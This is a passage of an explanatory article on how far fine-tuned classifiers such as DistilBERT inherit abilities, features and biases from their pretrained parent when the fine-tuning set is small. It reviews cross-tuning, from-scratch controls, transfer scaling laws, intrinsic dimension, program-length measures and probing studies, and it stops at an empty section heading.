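# How much a fine-tuned language model inherits from its pretrained parent when the training set is small

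## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to inherit its behaviour?

Most language models in use today are trained in two rounds. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of ordinary text, with no particular application in mind. In fine-tuning, they (or more often somebody else) continue the training on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The pretrained network is called the parent. Thousands of classifiers can share one parent, so its faults could reach all of them. Many people suspect that classifiers inherit these faults most fully when the fine-tuning set is small, which here means from a few hundred to about ten thousand labelled examples.

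### From hidden words to a classifier

Many text classifiers still follow a recipe from Google's *BERT* paper, in which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a network by hiding words from it. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the network to predict them from the text on both sides. This requires no human labelling, because the original text supplies the answers. Their corpus held 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. For the sentence "Hello I'm a ___ model", a network of this type gives "role" the highest probability, about 5%, followed by "fashion" and "business". Predicting well across billions of words takes some sensitivity to grammar, topic and tone, which people hope to reuse when they fine-tune the network.

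BERT is an encoder that turns each token in a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the base version). Each vector depends on the whole text, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. BERT also produces a vector for a special marker at the start of every text. Classifiers conventionally use this vector as a summary of the text, although Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful summary until fine-tuning makes it one.

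The running example is a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, built from DistilBERT and 1,000 labelled reviews. DistilBERT is a smaller relative of BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained it to imitate BERT, starting from half of BERT's layers, in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. It is old and tiny by the standards of 2026, but its parts are easy to count and people still use it (Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release* shows about 17 million downloads for the most common version).

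About 66 million parameters, the network's adjustable numbers or weights, come from the parent. Fine-tuning adds a classification head, the layers that turn the summary vector into one score per label. In the standard code from Hugging Face, the company that distributes DistilBERT, the head has two layers. The first maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers and has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 parameters. The second maps 768 numbers to two scores and has 768 × 2 + 2 = 1,538. The total is 592,130, a little under 1% of the classifier. These weights start as small random numbers and are not inherited from the parent. *Classification Heads in BERT and DistilBERT for Sequence Classification*, a forum thread, explains that the head has to supply the larger layer because DistilBERT, unlike BERT, does not already contain a counterpart.

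One step of fine-tuning then runs as follows. The software feeds a batch of labelled reviews, typically 32, through the encoder and the head, and converts each pair of scores into probabilities. If the probability on the correct label is p, the loss for that review is −log p. An untrained head gives each label about 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69; a probability of 0.9 on the correct label would bring the loss down to about 0.11. The software next works out, for every weight w, how the loss would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest form of the rule,

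w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the average loss over the batch and η is the learning rate. Devlin and colleagues used learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005 and went through each training set three times. With 1,000 reviews in batches of 32, that makes 96 updates. Each one adjusts the encoder as well as the head.

Chance also affects what the classifier does, so the parent and the dataset don't fully determine it. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, including the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times from the same parent, with different data orders and starting heads, and kept the best result. The smallest training sets in their main comparison had 2,500 and 3,500 examples.

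### The argument from size

The argument under examination has three steps:

1. The fine-tuning set is tiny beside the pretraining corpus.
2. Fine-tuning therefore only refines knowledge that the parent already stores.
3. The classifier's errors therefore originate in the parent.

The sizes are not in dispute. If a review runs to 20 words, 1,000 reviews contain 20,000 words, and the pretraining corpus, at 3.3 billion words, is 165,000 times as large. But the two inferences marked by "therefore" each need their own evidence.

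A small training set can have a large effect on a fine-tuned model's behaviour, because the labels determine which of the parent's distinctions the model uses and what it does with them. A thousand two-way labels on a set of reviews, for example, carry at most 1,000 bits of information. Yet if someone flipped every label and fine-tuned the same parent again on the same reviews, the new classifier should call good reviews bad and bad reviews good.

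Researchers often take something like the second step for granted. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says the dominant view is that fine-tuning mainly elicits abilities the parent already has, and cites work in which about 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. That evidence concerns models that write text, and does not necessarily apply to a classifier with a new head. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also points out that the usual statement of the view leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Critics have read it as implying that a model which already has the knowledge for a task should reach its best performance after very little fine-tuning, and have objected that many tasks require a good deal. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) shrinks the task data on the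 assumption, which may well be correct, that this "increases the dependence on pre-trained representations".

The step from refinement to blaming the parent is weaker still. Even if fine-tuning only selected among things the parent stores, the classifier could still go wrong because annotators mislabelled some of the reviews, because the 1,000 examples contained no sarcasm, or because one seed gave a worse run than another. *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) attributes errors to both the data and the parent. It puts many of its classifier's apparent errors down to the way others had collected and annotated the tweets. It also suggests that BERT's general knowledge is the main reason the classifier tended to label hateful tweets as merely offensive, and adds that the classifier may have been closer to the truth than the labels. The datasets had more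 than ten thousand tweets each, so they were not small in the sense used here, and the explanations came from reading through examples afterwards, without changing anything to see whether the errors would go away.

A DistilBERT classifier for film reviews shows how hard it can be to tell whether a behaviour was inherited. According to Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the classifier gives the sentence "This film was filmed in France" a probability of 0.89 for the positive label, but only 0.08 when Afghanistan replaces France. These scores don't show whether the parent learned grim associations from encyclopaedia articles about Afghanistan, or whether the roughly 67,000 training examples, again not a small set, mentioned war-torn countries mostly in unfavourable reviews.

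### The strong view

A recent and unusually complete statement of the case for inheritance comes from Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, who writes about "national" language models that turn out to be foreign ones with some local fine-tuning. Câmara holds that a model's behaviour is "fixed, to first order, by its pretrained parameters" and lists five things that a fine-tuned model takes from its base:

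- its knowledge, since fine-tuning mostly teaches format and adds new facts poorly;
- its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens;
- its associations, cultural defaults and opinions;
- its hidden contents, such as memorised training text and planted backdoors;
- its licence.

The list is broader than the question about classifiers. A licence is a legal condition rather than a behaviour, and memorised text matters little when a model outputs only a pair of scores. Câmara measured tokenizers directly and found, for instance, that the newest commercial tokenizer tested needs 6.8 times as many tokens for a text in Amharic as for the same text in English. But the claims about knowledge, opinions and backdoors rest on other people's studies, mostly of large text-generating models. Câmara also declares a conflict of interest, as the founder of a company that develops its own language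 models.

The tokenizer is the clearest case of inheritance, because fine-tuning usually leaves it unchanged. The most common version of DistilBERT first converts all text to lower case, so "Polish" and "polish" reach the network as the same token. The classifier can sometimes guess from context which one the writer meant, but no number of labelled examples will recover the capital letter. Anyone who needs it has to choose another parent, such as the version of DistilBERT that keeps capitals.

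### Four things that could pass down

The associations on Câmara's list are harder to judge, partly because "behaviour" covers several things that need not travel together.

Ability is how often the classifier is right on texts outside its training set. Internal features are the distinctions in the encoder's vectors, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers look for them by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors while leaving the encoder unchanged. A bias is a systematic tendency, such as giving lower scores to texts that mention a certain country. An individual error is a wrong label on a particular text.

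A fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's ability, features or decisions, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose two classifiers with the same parent each get 900 of 1,000 test reviews right. Their equal ability may well come from the parent. But if their mistakes were independent, they would share only about 10 of their 100 errors each, and it would be odd to attribute the other 90 to the parent. A classifier may also ignore features it inherits, for example if its vectors distinguish France from Afghanistan but it gives the difference no weight.

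The distinction matters most for bias, where official documentation tends to skip it. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base model (uncased)* reports that DistilBERT completes "The Black woman worked as a ___" with "waitress", "nurse", "maid" and "prostitute", while for a white man it offers trades such as blacksmith and carpenter. It adds that the bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model". *Bias and limitations*, part of Hugging Face's teaching material, likewise warns that fine-tuning on one's own data will not make the original model's bias disappear. These warnings are sensible, but the evidence given with them consists of blanks filled in by the parent, which does not establish that fine-tuned models inherit the bias. A classifier replaces the layer that fills in blanks with a new head, so any bias it inherits must come through the encoder's vectors. Whether that bias alters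 the labels has to be measured in the classifier.

### Inheritance as the result of a swap

The most usable definition is that a behaviour is inherited if it changes when the parent is swapped and persists when the fine-tuning data are swapped. This gives a meaning to the claim that an error originates in the parent, even if the parent has never labelled a review. To test for inheritance, take two parents and two training sets and fine-tune each parent on each set, which gives four classifiers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this design cross-tuning. They applied it to biases in judgement in two large language models, with fine-tuning sets of about 350,000 examples, far above the small range. They repeated each combination with three seeds. The repetition is essential because a difference between two parents is not evidence of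 inheritance if two seeds with the same parent differ by as much.

The invented figures below show how the results might fall for one fault, the share of politely worded complaints that a classifier labels positive.

| Classifier | Inherited | Due to the data | Due to both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A, dataset 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Parent A, dataset 2 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Parent B, dataset 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
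| Parent B, dataset 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The joint pattern could arise if parent A's vectors made politeness very easy to pick up and dataset 1 contained hardly any polite complaints. A classifier built from the two would then treat politeness as a sign of satisfaction. Dataset 2 has enough polite complaints to prevent this, and a classifier built from parent B would not learn the association from either dataset. Swapping either the parent or the data therefore removes all of the extra 20 percentage points. If we measure shares this way, the parent and the data are each responsible for 100% of the increase, and the shares add up to 200%.

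Biologists have faced this question in the debate over nature and nurture. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by volume. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, use the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. Practically every human diet contains it, so on Earth the gene explains all the variation in who falls ill. On an imaginary planet where everybody has the mutation and only diets vary, diet would explain all of it, even though the disease works the same way.

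A figure such as "80% inherited" depends on which parents and datasets are compared. The parent may seem to matter little if DistilBERT is compared with BERT, the model it imitates, but enormously if DistilBERT is compared with a network pretrained on another language. Changing the parent can also change more than the pretraining text. The two main models that Itzhak and colleagues compared also differ in architecture, so a fault that follows the parent may come from the architecture rather than from anything the parent learned. Separating these effects requires a control with the same architecture, trained on the same task data from random weights.

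An inherited fault is not necessarily permanent. Lewontin mainly objected to people assuming that no change of environment could alter a highly heritable trait. Phenylketonuria is inherited, for example, but doctors treat it by changing the patient's diet. Similarly, if a bias follows the parent across two training sets, a third designed to remove it might still work.

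## How much of the accuracy comes from pretraining?

Researchers can estimate how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from its parent by training the same network from scratch and seeing how much worse it does. They have also expressed the parent's contribution as the amount of task data it saves, the number of quantities that fine-tuning has to adjust, and the length of a computer program. These measures all concern ability, but they can give very different impressions of how much a model inherits.

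### Training the same network from random weights

A from-scratch control has the same architecture and the same task data as the fine-tuned model, but its weights start as random numbers. The contribution of pretraining is then

gain = A(parent) − A(random),

where A is accuracy on the same test set. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review classifier built from DistilBERT gets 88% of test reviews right and the same network trained from random weights gets 70%. Pretraining has added 18 percentage points.

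The improvement over guessing can't be divided into a share from pretraining and a share from the labelled reviews, because it depends on the two together. Guessing would get half of a balanced test set right, so the classifier is 38 points better than guessing, and pretraining would seem to account for 18/38, or 47%, of the improvement. But DistilBERT with an untrained head would also only guess, so by the same reasoning the 1,000 labelled reviews account for all 38 points, and the shares add up to 147%. Lewontin made the same argument about two men building a wall. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no meaningful way to say how much of the wall is due to each. A gain in points avoids the problem if it is understood as the gain from adding this parent to this dataset.

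In speech recognition, the gain from pretraining can be very large. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, fine-tuned 24 multilingual speech recognisers on 50 languages, with at most 1,000 recorded clips per language. The main runs combined all the languages, for a total of 42,816 clips. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate (roughly the percentage of characters that a transcript gets wrong) of 50.3% before fine-tuning and 13.5% afterwards. Networks with the same architectures but random starting weights stayed at least 60 percentage points behind. Good accuracy therefore required both pretraining and fine-tuning. On the 12 languages that none of the models officially supported, every model had an error rate of at least 46% before fine-tuning, and the best reached 11.7% afterwards. This suggests that much of what the parents contributed was not specific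 to the language.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* includes a similar comparison for text. Its subject was Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the training sets were far above the small range. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, the paper reports a best score of 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained ones, with up to 395,000 training examples. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "do not use commas", the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%, with up to 37,000 examples. (Gibberish can avoid commas too, which may be why random weights did so much better on this test.)

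Classifying reviews is easier than writing a transcript or a worked solution. A classifier can get some way by learning that "terrible" and "boring" tend to occur in bad reviews, and a network without pretraining could learn a little of that from 1,000 labelled reviews. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two labels, so the gain from pretraining could hardly exceed 50 points.

The result also depends on how well the control, a randomly initialized network, is tuned. The usual BERT recipe makes small changes to weights that are already good, and the 96 updates in the running example are unlikely to train a random network well. A fair comparison tunes the learning rate and the number of passes through the data separately for each network.

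### Counting the parent's help in task data

A gain of 18 points may be easy or hard to get by other means, such as collecting more labels. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) therefore measured the parent's contribution in units of data. They trained transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, while others had first learned to predict English text.

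For each pretrained model, they noted the loss it reached on unseen Python after fine-tuning. They then worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. This extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When task data are scarce, it follows a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings (the tables that supply each token's first vector). For the move from English text to Python, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

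Take 1,000 short Python functions of 300 characters each, so that D_F is 300,000. Let the model have 40 million parameters, which is about the size of DistilBERT without its embeddings. Then

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

According to the formula, pretraining helps as much as adding about 475 times the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set. Hernandez and colleagues found a factor of about 1,000 from their measured curves for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

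Another parent in the study learned from an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. For this parent, k is 210,000, α is 0.096, and β is unchanged. The table gives D_T as a multiple of the size of the fine-tuning set, calculated from the two formulas for a model with 40 million parameters.

| Fine-tuning set | Parent trained on text | Parent trained on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
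| 300,000 characters | 475 | 1,800 |
| 3 million characters | 72 | 230 |

Ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only about 1.5, so the parent contributes more relative to the fine-tuning set when that set is smaller, as is commonly suspected. The parent's pretraining data also matters. With the same 300,000 characters of Python, the parent whose pretraining included other code contributes almost four times as much as the one pretrained only on text.

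In the smallest case, 99.8% of the effective data comes from pretraining, but that percentage does not measure how much pretraining contributes to performance. Loss tends to fall slowly as data grow, by a similar proportion for each tenfold increase, and a 475-fold increase is less than three tenfold increases.

Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining came from English, not from Python that was in the English corpus by accident. Before any fine-tuning, the larger pretrained models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their corpus had been Python, so the researchers mixed in a further 0.3%. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times.

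Pretraining can also reduce accuracy. Models with only a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pretraining had set the weights in a way that later training could not fully undo. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled reviews has far less data than that.

The figure of 475 does not apply to those reviews, however. It comes from experiments that trained models to predict unlabelled code and scored them by loss. The experiments also used training settings designed for large datasets, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning-rate warmup had finished.

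How much a parent helps varies a good deal with the task, as Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found with a model of 2.8 billion parameters called Pythia. Barnett took 15 copies of the model saved at different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on very small samples (10 to 1,100 tokens, according to the paper) from five sources. The formula that Barnett fitted to the resulting losses was

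L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is a floor that no model can get below. A, α and β are constants fitted separately for each source. As pretraining continues without limit, A · p^−α shrinks to nothing and the loss above the floor becomes G · f^−β. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. Only more task data can reduce the loss that it leaves.

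With f = 1,000, the fitted values leave a gap of 0.11 above the floor for recent mathematics papers and 1.10 for biographies of people in an invented world. The larger gap makes sense because general text doesn't contain newly invented facts. The genome of a house cat also leaves only 0.11, which is less obvious. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high floor and how little structure it has for a model to learn. So a small gap may mean that pretraining can supply most of what there is to learn, or that there is not much to learn.

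### How few numbers fine-tuning has to adjust

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why ordinary fine-tuning works at all when a model has hundreds of millions of weights and only a few thousand examples. They restricted the training so that it could move the weights in only a few directions:

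θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the parent's weights, z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random rule that converts z into a change to the network's weights. Training adjusts only z, but each number in z moves every weight, in proportions drawn at random beforehand, so even with d = 200, training can change all the weights.

They repeated the training with different values of d to find the smallest one that reached 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. This value is called the intrinsic dimension. They measured it on MRPC, a task with about 3,700 examples in which a classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and on QQP, a similar task with about 363,000 pairs of questions. RoBERTa, in the table below, is a version of BERT with an improved pretraining recipe.

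| Parent | Dials needed for MRPC | Dials needed for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

At the usual four bytes per number, the 207 dials for RoBERTa-Large take up 828 bytes.

The more room good solutions take up, the fewer random directions a search needs to find one. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line through a given point will almost certainly miss a long, thin wire, but a random plane through the same point will almost certainly cut it. If the target were a large flat sheet, a random line would usually hit it. A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that good classifiers fill a large region within reach of the parent's weights.

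Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and measured its intrinsic dimension after every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily on six tasks as training went on, even though the model never saw the task data during pretraining. This decline is better evidence of the parent's contribution than the figure of 207 alone, because the architecture and the tasks stayed the same while the amount of pretraining changed. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

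But the 90% threshold is lenient, and a classifier that only just meets it is noticeably worse than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of cases right, the restricted version has to get only 76.5% right. Out of 1,000 cases, that allows 235 errors instead of 150, an increase of more than half.

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, repeated the exercise on bert-tiny, a miniature BERT with 4.4 million parameters. They used 8,000 labelled snippets from film reviews, kept the embeddings fixed and adapted the remaining 413,314 weights. They counted a run as successful if its training loss came close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Half of the runs succeeded with 1,792 or 2,560 dials (0.43% or 0.62% of the adapted weights), depending on the kind of random rule. Because the success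 criterion is different, these figures are not directly comparable with the 90% results.

Cheng and colleagues also trained two small image classifiers from random weights, and these needed far more, between 14% and 32% of their weights. The researchers warn against attributing the difference to pretraining, since the models, tasks and training budgets all differed. Their vision transformer with 1.8 million parameters, trained from random weights on 10,000 images, needed only 0.02% to 0.18%. Its target was easy to match, because the fully trained version got just 36% of images right on a ten-way task and 14% on a hundred-way task. A low percentage can therefore result from an easy target as well as from a good pretrained parent.

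### Measuring fine-tuning in bits

Counting adjustable numbers is a rough way to measure information, since one number can have many digits. The paper on task complexity counts bits instead. Its purpose was to give a precise form to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that fine-tuning mainly brings out what the parent has already learned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* defines three quantities for a task T and a target score δ:

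- C(T) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task.
- C(T|θ) is the length of the shortest such program when the program can also use the pretrained weights θ.
- I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ) is the information that the pretrained model contains about the task at that score.

Without a pretrained parent, a program that labels 90% of film reviews correctly has to contain all the information about English that the task requires. DistilBERT's encoder can supply most of that information.

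No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the experimenters built several kinds of program and measured their lengths. One kind stores compressed training examples, decompresses them, fine-tunes the parent on them and then answers the test questions. Another stores an already trained adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, at up to 16 bits per weight. A third stores a prompt of instructions or worked examples and puts it before each question, without changing the parent's weights. The measured length includes the script but not standard software libraries, and it doesn't reflect the effort spent finding the program.

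Olmo3-32B, a larger version of the model mentioned above, scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes). Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Much of the program was overhead, because the script alone takes 2,832 bits when the program fine-tunes on examples and 3,704 when it uses a prompt. That leaves about 1,500 bits for the examples or 650 for the prompt.

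Higher scores required much longer programs, so how much fine-tuning appears to add to the pretrained model depends on the target score. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long as the program that scored six points lower. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes, for its best GSM8K score. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, performance levelled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, which is roughly the space needed to store a complete new set of weights for the model.

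All of these lengths are upper bounds. A working program of 4,358 bits shows that the shortest one is no longer than that, but a much shorter one may exist. C(T) is even harder to estimate because it is the length of the shortest program that works without any pretrained model, and the paper does not estimate it. The difference between the two lengths, which would measure the parent's contribution, is therefore unknown. In theory it lies between zero and roughly the compressed length of the parent's weights. For DistilBERT, with 66 million weights of 32 bits each, that upper limit could be as high as 2.1 billion bits, which is too loose to be useful.

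In the running example, the 1,000 two-way labels carry at most 1,000 bits, but a program that fine-tunes on the reviews has to store the reviews as well as the labels. Storing a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 1/32 takes 5 bits. If that were typical, a review of 20 tokens would take 100 bits and 1,000 reviews would take 100,000 bits, a hundred times the maximum for the labels. The texts carry more information because a reviewer could have written so many different things. Fine-tuning uses this information, since each update depends on the words in the review as well as on its label.

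The labels may even take fewer than 1,000 bits to store if the parent can predict them well. If the parent gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing a few examples, each label takes only 0.15 bits and the whole set about 150.

A short program is evidence that the parent supplies most of the knowledge a task requires. But a few bits can still greatly change what the model does with that knowledge, as in the earlier flipped-label example.

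### Estimating fine-tuning's part in one response

The measures so far apply to a whole task. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) introduces one for single responses, called Tuning Contribution. It relies on a design used in many transformers, where each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives. Nuti and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on a prompt, and at every layer they also feed the same vectors to the parent's version of that layer. They treat the parent layer's output as the pretraining component and the difference between the two outputs as the fine-tuning component.

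They then add up each component over all layers, at the position of the last token. If P is the total for pretraining and F the total for fine-tuning, then

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖),

where ‖·‖ is the size of a vector, found by adding up its entries without their signs. With sizes of 90 for P and 10 for F, TuCo would be 0.1. The calculation requires both sets of weights, so outsiders cannot do it if the developer has kept the parent private.

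As a check, Nuti and colleagues compared excerpts from web pages, which resemble pretraining data, with chats of the kind that developers use for fine-tuning. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen excerpt at least 89% of the time. In the ninth, it did 63% of the time. They also made the fine-tuning component up to 25% stronger or weaker at every layer. This changed how often the models agreed with some political and religious statements, so the component does affect behaviour.

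The split is not entirely clean, because after the first layer, the vectors that reach the parent's layers already contain changes made by fine-tuning. The pretraining component therefore differs from what the parent would have computed on its own. A large component can also have little effect on the answer if the model's last step discards it. Nuti and colleagues tested chat models with up to 13 billion parameters, not classifiers with small training sets. A classifier's head has no counterpart in the parent, so the comparison would exclude its 592,130 weights.

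### Where pretraining added little

Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, trained models to predict the next step in a business process, such as approving a travel claim, from the steps so far. They compared two small versions of GPT-2, an older text-generating model from OpenAI, with transformers of similar design and size that started from random weights. They used seven event logs, which are records of the steps in such processes. Each log had between 15,730 and 1.1 million partial sequences before they set any aside for testing, so even the smallest was a little above the small range.

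The pretrained model sometimes did better than the one trained from scratch and sometimes did worse. On five of the seven logs, even much larger pretrained models did not beat a simple count-based method that predicts the step that most often follows the current one.

The reason may be that Weytjens and Weber had to replace GPT-2's input and output layers, so that each step became an arbitrary symbol rather than an English phrase. The models could not use what their parent had learned about the meaning of "approved" or "rejected". The models were also trained at a learning rate of 0.005, a hundred times the highest rate that Devlin and colleagues used for fine-tuning BERT. Most of the pretrained layers were frozen, but the first and last could have lost much of what they had learned. The result is a reason for caution mainly about tasks unlike pretraining, since a classifier for English reviews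 keeps its parent's vocabulary.

In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a more specialised parent would help. They continued pretraining FinBERT, a Finnish version of BERT, on about 125,000 text samples from pathology records. They had no labels for these samples, so they could not test a pathology classifier. Instead, they repeated the procedure on public Finnish texts, such as laws, news and parliamentary answers, and compared the original and specialised parents on those.

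With the encoder frozen and a simple classifier trained on 500 labelled texts, the specialised parents did slightly better. The gain in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, ranged from 0.001 to 0.077. It was smallest for news articles that FinBERT had seen in its original pretraining and largest for the parliamentary answers.

Luisto and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network a few times. They report that the two parents then performed similarly and that the benefit of the extra pretraining was "largely washed out". These runs were exploratory and the paper gives no figures for them, so the finding is only suggestive. It does illustrate how a difference between two parents can be visible in their vectors and nearly disappear from the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers. It is not evidence that pretraining as a whole contributed little, because both parents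 had learned from the same 13.5 billion tokens of general Finnish and the experiment had no control with random weights.

### The same gain from different errors

Even a large, well-measured gain does not show which errors come from the parent. In the invented example at the start, the classifier built from DistilBERT would make 120 errors on 1,000 reviews and the from-scratch network 300. The gain would be 18 points if pretraining corrected 180 errors and introduced none, but also if it corrected 210 and introduced 30 on reviews that the from-scratch network would have got right.

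Those 30 reviews would be the natural place to look for inherited errors, although some might only reflect a different seed. Finding them requires comparing the two networks' answers review by review, because none of the measures above would reveal them. Effective data, intrinsic dimension and the length of a program that reaches a given accuracy all depend on a total loss or score. TuCo applies to single texts, but a high or low value doesn't indicate that the answer is wrong.

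## Does a small training set teach the model anything new?

An accuracy score doesn't measure how fine-tuning changed the parent model. To find out, researchers can train the same probe on the encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning. If the probe can still predict a feature from the vectors afterward, the vectors still encode that feature.

### What a thousand examples change inside BERT

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, made this comparison with BERT. They fine-tuned it on five tasks, using either the full training set or only 7,000, 2,500 or 1,000 examples, with five passes through the data each time. One of their probes classified sentences by whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Using the parent's last layer, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how many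 percentage points the probe gained or lost after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | Size of full set | Full set | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −3.5 | −2.3 |
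| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |

After fine-tuning on all 364,000 question pairs, the word-order probe's accuracy was 54.1%, little better than guessing, but after 1,000 pairs it was still 80.2%. A probe for words that don't fit their sentence lost 10.5 points with the full set and 0.2 points with 1,000 pairs. Training on 2,500 question pairs did less damage than training on 1,000, but this difference means little because most of these runs used a single seed, and the few that Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated varied by about a point. The damage was also greater in layers closer to the output. In the second of BERT's twelve layers, no training set changed the word-order probe's accuracy by more than about two points.

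Fine-tuning can also make a feature easier for a probe to detect. On the grammar task, training on 1,000 examples improved the word-order probe's score by 4.9 points, presumably because swapping two words often makes a sentence ungrammatical. The parent's vectors already contained most of the word-order information, and training on the labels made it more prominent.

A larger training set brings more variety, but it also brings more updates. To separate the two, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the full question-pair set for a single pass, then gave the smaller sets the same number of updates. That means going through 7,000 pairs about 50 times. The difference almost disappeared. The word-order probe got 73.3% with the full set, 0.1 points less with 7,000 pairs and 1.8 points more with 2,500. The inference task gave a similar result. (They did not repeat the test with 1,000 examples.)

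So a small training set limits how much the parent changes mainly because people usually stop after a few passes. The running example gets 96 updates. A hundred passes through the same 1,000 reviews would take about 3,200 updates and would probably change considerably more of the encoder.

However, a model that keeps nearly everything from its parent can still be much less accurate than one fine-tuned on more data. In the inference task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT got 83.2% right with the full training set and 60.2% with 1,000 examples. Guessing would get about 33%, so 1,000 examples gave roughly half of the full set's improvement over guessing. The gap was smaller on film reviews, which are easier to classify. BERT scored 92.8% on them with 67,000 examples and 86.8% with 1,000.

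Out of 1,000 film reviews, the classifier with the small training set gets 132 wrong, and the one with the large set, fine-tuned from the same parent, gets 72 wrong. More data can therefore correct at least 60 of the 132 errors, or 45%, and at least 230 of the 398 errors on the inference task. The parent did not make these errors inevitable, though it may have contributed to them, since a better parent might have needed fewer examples.

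Mehrafarin and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on one task after another. When the two training sets were of similar size, as with film reviews and grammar, the probe results were close to those for the latest task alone. But after BERT had been fine-tuned on the full set of question pairs, further training on 3,600 paraphrases did not restore its word-order feature. Anyone who fine-tunes an already heavily fine-tuned model on 1,000 examples should treat that model as the parent, rather than the original BERT.

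### A thin wrapper over old abilities

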